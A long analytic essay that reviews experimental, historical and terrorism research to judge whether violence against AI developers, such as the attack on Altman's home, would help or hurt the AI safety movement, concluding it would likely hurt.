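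A commenter on LessWrong, discussing the attack on Altman's home, reported this as an effect of 0.25 for nonviolent protest and −0.04 for violent protest, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The first figure overstates the effect of nonviolent protest, because 0.25 is the difference between nonviolent and violent tactics. In the studies that also had a control condition, nonviolence raised support by only 0.17 relative to the control, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.09), and violence did not raise it. The commenter's −0.04 presumably compares violent protest with the control.

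Whether such a result counts as backfiring depends on what people would otherwise have read. If crime stories replace news of peaceful protest, as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts, the movement loses the 0.25. If the public would otherwise have heard nothing about the movement, the average loss is close to zero. But a null result doesn't show that violence is harmless. The interval allows for a loss about three quarters as large as the gap between peaceful and violent protest, or a gain about half as large. An average near zero could also hide large losses for some movements and gains for others.

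Another commenter distrusted the whole literature, arguing that nobody wants to write a paper saying that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. If so, including the missing studies would raise the average, and a few would be enough to turn −0.04 into a small gain. But researchers do publish results that favour radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues did so in 2022, four years after publishing evidence against violent protest, and before their second experiment they publicly registered predictions in both directions. I doubt publication bias is hiding a large benefit, though it could be hiding a small one.

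The same commenter argued that successful violent groups frighten people into not calling them violent, or into blaming the other side. An online survey can't measure this effect, because the people taking it have nothing to fear from the protesters they read about. Intimidation may well silence critics where an armed group controls a neighbourhood. It would do much less for people who want a treaty on AI, because they need support from governments and voters, and a few scattered attackers can't force them to give it.

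### Who has a reputation to lose

Violence reduces public support for some movements more than others. In their 2018 experiment, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg recruited 800 people online and gave each of them one of four newspaper articles about a white nationalist protest and an anti-racist counter-protest. They based the articles on real events in Charlottesville and Berkeley but invented some details, according to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018). Both sides were peaceful in one version, and one or both were violent in the other three. In the versions where the anti-racists were violent, they knocked a man down, used pepper spray, and punched and kicked someone lying on the ground.

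When only the anti-racists were violent, readers found them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, while support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists didn't reduce their own support, because readers already thought them extremely unreasonable. It also didn't increase support for the anti-racists overall.

So a movement loses the most support when people start out thinking well of it. The AI safety movement includes respected researchers whose warnings carry weight partly because they seem sensible, so it probably has more to lose than a group the public already despises. The rise in support for the victims worries me more. If readers warmed to white nationalists who had been attacked, they would presumably sympathise more easily with an AI company's staff.

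### Less support for the cause as well

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested whether extreme tactics reduce support for a movement and for its cause. It reported six experiments, three of them preregistered, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less, and their earlier views on the issue made little difference.

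These experiments are the most direct evidence that bad behaviour can reduce support for an idea. But Feinberg and colleagues count an action as extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. That includes blocking a highway, which isn't violence on any of the definitions discussed earlier. A firebombing would presumably reduce support more than blocking a highway, but the experiments don't measure how much more.

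In their last three experiments, Feinberg and colleagues also found that support fell because people thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports a similar result from a preregistered experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Nonviolent tactics won much more support than violent ones, mainly because people thought nonviolence was morally better rather than because they expected it to work. This fits nablatheta's suggestion that violence fails largely because people think it is wrong.

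The public probably sees some extreme actions as justified, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). Feinberg and colleagues accept that public support isn't always the aim. Some activists who are outraged or think change is impossible act to express themselves, without calculating the effect. Evidence about public opinion is unlikely to dissuade them.

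Other activists do weigh the consequences but misjudge them. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. Its experiments on the public found that such tactics reduced support. Under the unilateralist's curse, an act can go ahead if just one person overestimates its value, and this overestimate seems to have been fairly common among activists.

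#### Does the extra publicity make up for it?

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes a choice between keeping public support and using extreme tactics to get the attention of people in power. James Özden of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks the experiments leave out half of this trade-off. As the online notes *Feinberg et al., 2020* summarize his critique, everyone in an experiment reads about a protest, whether moderate or extreme, but in the real world far more people hear about the extreme one. An extreme protest may therefore do less good per reader and still do more good overall.

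Wider coverage could make up for an attack's weaker effect on each reader, but only if that effect is positive. The figures from the meta-analysis give a rough idea of how much coverage an attack would need. If a peaceful protest raises support by 0.17 per reader and an attack raises it by 0.12, the most favourable figure in its interval, the attack would need only about 40% more readers to match the protest, and a firebombing would easily get them. But if the effect is −0.04, each extra reader slightly reduces support, and at −0.19 wide coverage would greatly reduce support for the movement.

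Attention might still help in a way these figures don't measure. Another LessWrong commenter compared unlawful violence to a hunger strike, since both show the public that some people think the situation is desperate. But unlike a hunger striker, who suffers himself, someone who hurts other people also gives the public a reason to think he is dangerous. The 2020 experiments suggest that people often hold such behaviour against the cause.

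### When a violent flank helps the moderates

Most of these experiments test how extreme tactics affect public support for the movement that uses them. But nearly everyone in the AI safety movement rejects violence, so the more relevant question is how violence by someone else on their side affects support for peaceful groups. The strongest experimental evidence against the negative flank effect comes from two experiments Simpson and colleagues published in 2022.

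Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either moderate or radical tactics and either a moderate or a radical agenda, so the researchers could separate the effects of tactics from those of agenda. The second was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of animal products. In the climate experiment, it was to stop using fossil fuels within a year.

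Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale for animal rights and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale for climate. Both effects were about *d* = 0.14. In the climate experiment, radical tactics also made people more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Party loyalty did not change the effect, so Republicans did not use the radicals as an excuse to condemn the moderates.

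For *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues independently ran two similar experiments with more clearly violent groups. Participants read a made-up newspaper article about two groups, one of which was always peaceful. The researchers compared opinions of that group when the other was violent and when it was also peaceful.

| Experiment | Participants | What the radical group did | Gain for the moderates (*d*) |
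|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blocked traffic and office entrances, covered streets and meat trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers and meat producers | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, food at a British university | 485 | Harassed people verbally and physically, and injured a security guard | 0.50 |
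| Dasch and colleagues, fracking in the United States | 455 | Rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property | 0.16, not significant |

The largest gain came in a dispute about university catering, in which someone was hurt. The fracking experiment is closer to the AI case because it included an attack on the home of a person with power over the issue. The gain in that experiment could easily be due to chance, though people who already sympathised with environmental causes supported the moderates significantly more. Dasch and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the difference. Participants in the fracking experiment read that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, whereas the university article described no shared history.

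These results count against the claim that violence always harms peaceful groups on the same side, but they don't show that it helps the movement as a whole. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. The contrast also depends on one group remaining peaceful. When both groups were violent in Dasch and colleagues' experiments, support for the main group was much lower than when both were peaceful (2.57 compared with 3.36 in the British experiment, and 2.65 compared with 3.56 in the American one).

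Although radical tactics made the moderates more popular, Simpson and colleagues found no detectable effect on support for wider goals, such as eating less meat and adopting climate policies. That is better for radicals than the 2020 finding that extreme tactics usually reduce support for the cause, perhaps because these participants also read about a peaceful group. But AI campaigners want a treaty or a law, and an attack that made a few more people like PauseAI without increasing support for a ban would do little to help them get one.

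#### Why the effect might be smaller outside the survey

In all four experiments, people read about a moderate group alongside either a radical group or a second moderate group. None had people read about one moderate group alone. Part of the gain could therefore arise because a peaceful group stands out less when another peaceful group is doing much the same thing. The experiments don't quite test the effect of a real attack, which usually comes on top of whatever peaceful groups are already doing.

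Simpson and colleagues warn that their design also favours a positive effect because people read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast obvious. With more time between them, people might carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates. Someone who reads about a firebombing in April and first hears of PauseAI in July may remember only that the attacker was worried about AI, and so associate PauseAI with the attack.

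The climate experiment also showed a hint of guilt by association. Participants who read about radical tactics thought that other people supported the moderates more, and this seemed to raise their own support. When Simpson and colleagues controlled for this perceived support, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. This kind of analysis can't firmly establish causes, but it suggests that contrast and guilt by association may operate together, with contrast having the stronger effect in this case.

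In the published averages, radical tactics raised support for the moderates less when the radical group's agenda was also radical. In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 4.90 to 5.32 when that group had a moderate agenda, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when it had a radical one. In the climate experiment, the gains were about 5 points and 2.6 points respectively. The difference between agendas is not statistically significant in either experiment, so it may be chance. If it is real, a radical group that wants to shut down the whole AI industry would help moderates less than the main result implies.

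### What is missing for AI

No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have tested how AI activism, whether violent or peaceful, affects public support. Applying these results to AI therefore assumes that people would react to an attack on an AI developer much as they react to attacks on meat producers and fossil fuel companies. They may not, because the public knows roughly what climate campaigners want and why, while many people might first encounter the idea of human extinction from AI in a report about an attack motivated by it.

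The participants also read about named organisations with distinct tactics. A lone attacker doesn't belong to such an organisation, and the public may be unsure which groups he agrees with. This could protect peaceful groups, because people may see him simply as a criminal, but it could also harm them if people know only that he shared the groups' fear.

Opponents have a strong motive to encourage the second interpretation. In the experiments, nobody told participants that the moderates were responsible for the radicals, but The Dossier and OpenAI's Chris Lehane both connected the attack on Altman's home with what people had been saying about AI. Simpson and colleagues expect such links to weaken, and perhaps reverse, the positive effect. They also expect the effect to be stronger when moderates publicly distance themselves from radicals, which PauseAI has done.

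They also suggest that moderates may benefit from "strategically deploying and calling attention to radical flanks". That might be reasonable advice about a group that blocks traffic, but a safety group that encouraged violence to look moderate would be an accomplice, and it would no longer look moderate if anyone found out. Even drawing attention to a stranger's attack could look like an attempt to benefit from it.

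Almost all research of this kind shares some problems. Participants read short texts and report their opinions straight away, often for a small payment. They can say they would join a protest without having to do it. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of the research, sets laboratory experiments aside because what people say in them may not carry over to real behaviour, and relies on studies of actual protests instead. Its author discloses having donated to PauseAI US and wanting to find that protests work.

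The violence in the experiments is also fairly mild compared with trying to kill someone. One experiment on independence movements did include bombings, alongside demonstrations and occupations. But Epicenter's *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs* explains that the researchers left out spontaneous violence, such as throwing Molotov cocktails, because they wanted tactics that groups usually plan in advance.

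A better test of the AI case would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people a report of a firebombing at a developer's home, wait several weeks, and then describe a peaceful group that wants a treaty. Some participants would read the group's condemnation of the attack, others would read a company's claim that the group's rhetoric had caused it, and a control group would not hear about any attack. The researchers should then measure support for the treaty as well as for the peaceful group.

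## The historical record of violent and nonviolent campaigns

Historical records show how governments, voters and soldiers responded to real violence, while experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading about it. Opponents of attacks on AI developers often say that the historical record supports them, and members of Stop AI liked to cite a book about it by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Most of the evidence favours peaceful methods, but some careful studies point the other way, and hardly any of the campaigns sought anything like a worldwide limit on a technology.

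The record also has a problem researchers call *selection*, because movements are not assigned their tactics at random, as they would be in an experiment. A movement may turn violent because it is already losing or because the state has attacked its members. Violent movements would then fail more often than peaceful ones even if violence did not hurt their chances.

### Campaigns against regimes and occupiers

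*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), an article that preceded the book, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Its most often quoted finding is that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth left out the American civil rights movement because its aims were different.

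Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and visibly contributed to the result. They put smaller gains, such as limited autonomy, in a separate category. They counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures, which probably lowers the measured success rate of long insurgencies.

Stephan and Chenoweth explain nonviolent campaigns' higher success rate mainly by participation and legitimacy. Far more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla army. A government can easily justify shooting at people who shoot first, but it may lose support at home and abroad if it shoots at unarmed crowds. Its officials also find it easier to bargain with people who aren't killing their colleagues. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that nonviolent ones were more than six times as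 likely to succeed fully as violent ones. They also expected nonviolence to make soldiers and police more likely to change sides, but found no significant effect.

A gap of this size could arise even if tactics made no difference, because movements with better prospects may be more likely to stay peaceful. Suppose 100 movements each have a 60% chance of success whatever methods they use, and another 100 each have a 20% chance. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second stay peaceful while the rest turn violent, on average 52% of the peaceful movements will succeed and 28% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth control for how democratic the government was, how long the campaign lasted, and whether foreign states helped either side. None of these factors measures how poor a movement's prospects looked when it chose its methods, and Stephan and Chenoweth make only "tentative causal claims".

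Stephan and Chenoweth's list may also be missing some failed nonviolent campaigns, since historians are less likely to record a protest movement that collapsed in its first month. They call this the study's major limitation, and they asked experts to suggest missing campaigns. To explain the whole gap in success rates, the list would have to be missing slightly more than one failed nonviolent campaign for every nonviolent campaign it includes.

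But the list of violent campaigns also omits failures. Most of its entries come from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a group that the police broke up after one bombing doesn't appear. The 26% success rate therefore applies to movements big enough to fight a war, and a few arsonists could expect a much lower one.

#### Which campaigns count as nonviolent

Many campaigns are mixed. The African National Congress in South Africa used both violent and nonviolent methods, and in other countries armed and peaceful groups pursued the same aim at the same time. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as nonviolent if it was "primarily or entirely" so, and as violent if its participants used a significant amount of violence, which leaves a lot to judgement.

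Critics say that this comparison hides a good deal of rioting on the nonviolent side. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley point out that crowds in supposedly nonviolent campaigns often threw stones, burned buildings or fought the police. They studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots, like peaceful protests, tended to accompany political liberalisation. This finding also suffers from selection, because people may riot when they sense that a regime is weakening. Still, the critics seem right that the 53% figure is little help in judging whether some stone-throwing ruins an otherwise peaceful movement, because it comes from comparing mostly unarmed mass movements with wars.

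Chenoweth and Schock's 2015 study of radical flanks found that, among 106 mass nonviolent campaigns, having an armed group on the same side made no clear difference to success overall. But it was associated with lower participation, which in turn reduced the chance of winning. Other researchers have found that terrorism on the fringe of a peaceful campaign can bring the campaign substantial gains if the campaign has a hierarchy and a central leadership. The government then has someone to make a deal with and a reason to prefer them to the terrorists. The AI safety movement has no such leadership, so nobody could negotiate on its behalf.

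#### Falling success rates

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth suggests that this is because campaigns have become smaller on average, they rely too much on street demonstrations, more of them have violent fringes, and governments have learned how to wear them down.

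Only about 8% of violent revolutions succeeded in the same period, so the advantage of nonviolence grew from about two to one to about four to one even as its own success rate fell. The decline therefore doesn't help the case for violence, though a desperate person could fairly reply that both success rates are now low.

### Does terrorism win concessions?

Research on terrorism is a closer comparison, because most people who imagine attacking an AI company are not planning a civil war. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 aims from standard descriptions of the groups and found that the groups had achieved three of them, or 7%. Economic sanctions, which scholars regard as a weak tool, achieve their aims about 34% of the time, according to the most authoritative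 study he cites.

His scoring was generous to the groups. He credited terrorism with every success, even if a peace process had helped, and did not deduct anything for reprisals that set a group back. He also counted partial successes, though not "limited" ones, which would have raised the success rate to 17%.

Abrahms argues that a group's choice of target matters most. He separated groups that mainly attacked civilians from those that mainly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats. Sorting his list of 42 aims in this way gives the following totals.

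| Main target | Aims | Achieved | Achieved, including limited successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| Military or diplomatic | 14 | 3 | 4 |

The contrast is striking, but the three successes came from only two groups. Hezbollah had two of them, driving international peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which they still held when Abrahms wrote. The Sri Lankan army destroyed them three years later. Both groups had large armed forces and wanted territory, so their successes give no reason to think that someone acting alone against a technology would succeed.

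Nine of the 42 aims fit neither of Abrahms's main categories, territory and ideology. Five of the nine were to make governments cut ties with one another. For example, two Greek groups tried to end their country's ties with the United States. These are the closest aims in the study to a demand for a particular policy, and the groups achieved none of the nine.

#### Groups that won and stopped

Abrahms used an official list so that he could not pick out famous victories. But every group on it was still active in 2001, so it omits any group that got what it wanted and disbanded before then. This resembles the complaint at the start of this report that people remember violent winners as liberators.

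He has since answered it by going through the usual examples. According to *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*, the Irgun (a Jewish group that fought British rule in Palestine), the African National Congress and Hezbollah all concentrated on military and other government targets, and did not win by attacking civilians. Anyone can check which targets a group attacked without knowing whether it won, so this reply does not simply define the successes away.

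*The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) repeated the comparison with 125 violent campaigns and again found that those against civilians were significantly less effective. According to a later review, *The effectiveness of terrorism*, Abrahms took account of how strong each side was and how much the group wanted. This addresses part of the selection problem, since weak groups may attack civilians because they can't fight an army, but it can't account for unmeasured differences. Abrahms grants that terrorism occasionally works, but in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) he calls those cases "the exception that proves the rule".

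These studies are also limited because they compare violent groups only with other violent groups. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016), Page Fortna argues that a success rate means little without a comparison to similar groups that avoided terrorism. She compared rebel groups in civil wars and found that those using terrorism were less likely to win or gain concessions, although their wars lasted longer. Her result supports Abrahms's conclusion with a better comparison, but again only for armed rebels.

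#### Why governments don't believe limited demands

Abrahms bases his explanation on correspondent inference theory, a theory in social psychology that people infer what someone wants from the effects of his actions. An attack on civilians brings death and fear, so the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, even if they have asked only for the withdrawal of some troops. The government then sees no point in making concessions, because it doesn't believe they would satisfy the attackers. Abrahms finds this reaction in Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999, in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in Israel during the first Palestinian uprising.

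He counts businesses as civilian targets, so attacks on AI companies would fall into the category with no full successes. If the theory is right, a man who sets fire to an executive's house to get a treaty will convince few people that he wants one. They are more likely to conclude that he hates the executive, or technology in general. Officials would also doubt that signing anything would stop the attacks.

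#### Israeli opinion moved towards concessions

The best evidence against Abrahms comes from Israel. In *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared Israeli districts with more and fewer attacks between 1988 and 2006. Attacks made people living nearby more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially among groups that usually leaned right. Voters moved to right-wing parties, but those parties had moved left. Beyond a certain level of violence, further attacks made Israelis less willing to compromise.

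Comparing places and years within one country is a stronger method than comparing whole movements, because the cause, the enemy and the government are the same throughout. The study deserves at least as much weight as Abrahms's, and it contradicts the idea that violence against civilians always hardens opinion.

Both findings could be true, because Abrahms asks whether groups achieved their stated goals, while Gould and Klor ask whether the public became more willing to concede some of them. For example, Hamas could fail to destroy Israel while Israelis grew more willing to leave the West Bank. Gould and Klor also say they did not test whether nonviolent methods would have achieved more.

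Their result probably depends on fear among ordinary Israelis, who could hope that giving up land would make their own buses and cafés safer. Most voters have no reason to think that an attack on an AI company threatens them, so they would feel little pressure to make concessions, though the company's staff might feel a great deal.

### Protest and public opinion

Studies of protest in democracies are closer to the situation of AI campaigners, who need to persuade voters and legislators. The most thorough, Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), traced how black-led protests in the United States affected the news, public opinion and presidential elections between 1960 and 1972. Wasow classed a protest as violent based on what the protesters did, regardless of what the police did. His main source on violent protests included only events that involved at least 30 people and caused noticeable injury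 or damage to property.

Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties farther away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. He treats the Democratic share as a rough measure of support for the protesters' cause because the Democrats were the party of civil rights by the mid-1960s.

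After Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week. They might have broken out in places where white voters were turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to predict where violence occurred. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise change how people vote in November. He estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties. As a check, he looked at rain before the assassination and later in April, when there were few protests, and found no link with the vote.

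These estimates are at least three times as large as the 1.6 to 1.8 points Wasow got from simpler comparisons for the same month, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. He used a figure near the low end to simulate the 1968 election without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs. The simulation assumes every vote Humphrey recovered would have come from Nixon.

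Wasow thinks news coverage explains much of this. When police attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers wrote about rights, and the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. When protesters were violent, newspapers wrote about riots, and by August 1967 about 41% called crime and disorder the most important problem. This supports the prediction in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* that crime stories would crowd out the arguments. It also suggests that attention is a poor measure of success, since both kinds of protest got a lot of it.

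#### Money for the moderates

Moderate civil rights groups nevertheless gained funding in these years. Herbert Haines, in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), tracked the outside income of seven organisations from 1957 to 1970. As parts of the movement became more radical and riots spread, much more money went to moderate groups such as the National Urban League, especially from foundations, companies and the federal government. Haines concluded that radicals had made the moderates more attractive to white donors. His study is the classic evidence from outside the laboratory for a positive radical flank effect.

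Haines had no comparison group, so other explanations are possible. Donors may have been rewarding the moderates for their victories in Congress, or white sympathy may have been growing anyway. His term "radicalization" also covered both violence and demands for black power, and his figures can't separate the two.

Haines's and Wasow's findings are compatible, since moderate organisations could raise more money while the country elected a president who had campaigned on law and order. For AI campaigners, the election result matters more than the donations, because a well-funded group still needs a government that will listen to it.

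#### Los Angeles and Barcelona

A riot can also win votes for a cause. In 1992 a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black motorist, and people in Los Angeles rioted for several days. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, compared votes on education measures before and after the riot. Support for spending on public schools rose markedly, mainly because the riot had mobilised both black and white voters. Many of them were still voting more than a decade later.

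Comparing the same city before and after the riot removes many of the differences between violent and peaceful movements. But it can't separate the riot's effect from that of the verdict that provoked it, since the acquittal alone might have brought angry people to the polls. The finding is still hard to dismiss, and other research that Wasow cites also found gains from unrest, including higher welfare spending under some conditions and business support for affirmative action. Further studies found that cities spent more on police, so governments apparently responded with both concessions and repression.

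Enos urges caution about drawing lessons from the 1960s. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of that decade took place near a peak of racial tension and were far more destructive than recent unrest. The same caution applies to the riot he studied, because a riot involving thousands of people shows that many share a grievance, and their neighbours may vote to do something about it, while an attack by one person shows only that the attacker was angry enough to act.

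Rioting in Spain reduced support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful protest against austerity and corruption. In *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (2019), Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used a survey that happened to be under way when riots broke out in Barcelona, comparing people interviewed before the riots with people interviewed after. Support was about 12 percentage points lower in the second group. Committed supporters hardly changed their minds, and most of the loss came from weak supporters, opponents and people with no strong view.

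This design handles selection well because the survey was scheduled independently of the riot, but it captures only the immediate reaction. The case also resembles the situation of a peaceful movement that becomes associated with other people's violence. The AI safety movement needs to win over the same kind of people who turned away from 15-M, since few voters have firm opinions on AI safety yet.

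### What carries over to AI

An AI safety advocate who condemned the attack on Altman's home admitted that it is unclear how Chenoweth's findings apply to the movement, because the campaigns she studied sought independence or regime change, while his seeks a narrower policy change. He expected nonviolence to matter even more in this case, but did not say why.

One reason may be that the policy has to hold in several countries at once. A revolution succeeds when one government falls, whereas a ban on superintelligence needs at least the United States and China. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign had to succeed separately in two countries, with the odds that Stephan and Chenoweth found. A nonviolent campaign would succeed 28% of the time and a violent one 7%, making the nonviolent campaign four times as likely to succeed, rather than twice. Governments influence each other, so the real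 odds can't simply be multiplied, but violence that alienated either country would be enough to defeat the agreement.

Another reason is that rebels can sometimes win without persuading their opponents. An insurgency that captures the capital can govern it, and one that wears down an occupying army can wait for the troops to leave. A ban on dangerous AI would need inspectors, courts and cooperative officials for decades, so supporters who used violence would frighten the people whose help they need. Groups with larger aims also gain less, according to reviews of terrorism research, and stopping a technology everywhere is among the largest aims a group could have.

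However, some of the advantage of nonviolence may not carry over to AI campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute much of it to the backlash when a regime attacks unarmed people. Governments aren't shooting at AI protesters, so campaigners can't count on public outrage about repression to bring in recruits. The 53% success rate is also for campaigns of strikes, boycotts and mass defiance, which Stephan and Chenoweth distinguish from lobbying and elections. A movement that mostly writes papers and briefs officials can't assume it would succeed as often.

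Commenters on LessWrong cite the American and Russian revolutions, which were violent and succeeded, as counterexamples to the claim about nonviolence. They also cite the Weathermen, who carried out bombings in the United States in the 1970s, because many of them later found comfortable jobs, some at universities. Someone replied that the claim was meant for states with functioning police, which excludes the revolutions. The Weathermen's careers show that society forgave some of them, but the group never achieved its goal of overthrowing the American government.

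The studies of voters are probably the best guide, because they concern policy in democracies and deal with selection more carefully. Violence hurt the cause in Wasow's elections and in Barcelona, but helped it in Los Angeles. In Los Angeles, many local people already felt the grievance and could vote within weeks on a measure that addressed it. AI safety has neither advantage at present, so violence seems more likely to hurt its cause, as it did in the other two cases.

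A few violent acts were enough to attach the label "ecoterrorism" to the environmental movement, though the great majority of environmentalists never used force. When the advocate who condemned the attack on Altman's home looked into what the "ecoterrorists" had done, he found little beyond the arson and tree-spiking mentioned earlier. But the label doesn't measure how much support environmentalists lost, and they went on to win many laws.

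## Whether researchers, companies and computing power can be replaced

The historical record mostly shows whether violence wins concessions, but some attackers might not want concessions. They might hope only to slow the work by removing people or equipment, even if voters turn against them. Whether that could succeed depends on how easily the people and equipment could be replaced.

### Yudkowsky's argument

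In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that other people and companies would make up for several possible losses to AI development. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut it down, his employers would fire and replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would take jobs at other companies. If a government ruined one developer, the others would buy the chips it no longer wanted, because demand exceeds supply. If the person about to make the next discovery died accidentally, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

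He contrasts this with causes where results are roughly proportional to effort. Stopping one coal-fired power plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air and leaves the world slightly cooler a century later, even if every other plant goes ahead. But shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody and delay extinction by less than 5%, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of people doing it.

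This contrast proves less than it seems to. A petition for a treaty also saves nobody unless governments sign the treaty, but Yudkowsky still wants people to campaign for one because campaigning makes a treaty more likely. Someone who favours sabotage could say the same about delay. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly complained that "violence doesn't help at all" differs from "violence helps less than the alternatives", and that the essay relies too much on the first claim. So the argument depends on how long a delay each kind of loss would cause, and on how much that delay is worth.

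### Losing a leader

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November, the board agreed to take him back.

In one sense this counts against replaceability, since the staff plainly didn't regard Altman as interchangeable with the two interim chief executives. But if he had stayed out, most of the staff would probably have moved to a richer company and continued their work there. The board had full legal authority to remove him, but it could not keep him away from the work for even a week.

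Other departures have created new developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. OpenAI went on to build GPT-4 without them, and Anthropic became a second frontier developer. Mira Murati, the first of Altman's stand-ins, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines. Its best model of July 2026 scored about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests. OpenAI had reached that level with GPT-5 eleven months earlier.

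Political scientists disagree about what happens when armed groups lose their leaders. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases in which governments killed or captured a leader between 1945 and 2004. It found that groups that lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than groups that hadn't, and that large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 groups and found that those that lost a leader did end sooner, though the effect faded as groups got older. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones, which is a better design because whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. It found that governments were more likely to win after a successful attempt.

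So some organisations do suffer when they lose a leader. But Price's explanation suggests that companies should cope much better than the groups he studied. He argues that succession is hard for terrorist groups because they are violent, secret and held together by a leader's personal authority. A company has a board, deputies and written records, and its staff have contracts with the firm rather than with its leader.

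### Losing a scientist

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more and made up for the fall within about five years. The outsiders' papers were also more likely than usual to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who was still alive.

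An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010), found that after a star scientist died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Individuals can therefore be hard for their collaborators to replace, even if the field recovers. The field may also recover in a different direction, which for AI could be safer or more dangerous. Academic biology moves much more slowly than AI development, so the five years may not apply to AI.

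Simultaneous discovery is the other classic evidence that many advances don't depend on any one person. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The historian Derek de Solla Price later modelled this by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. He thought the record of multiple discoveries fitted this pattern reasonably well.

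The model supports Yudkowsky's claim less than the list does. Of the 632 apples that somebody reaches, 58% are reached by only one person and would have stayed on the tree if that person had stayed at home. They would still be there for the next round of pickers, though, and Yudkowsky claims only that somebody finds another piece within months.

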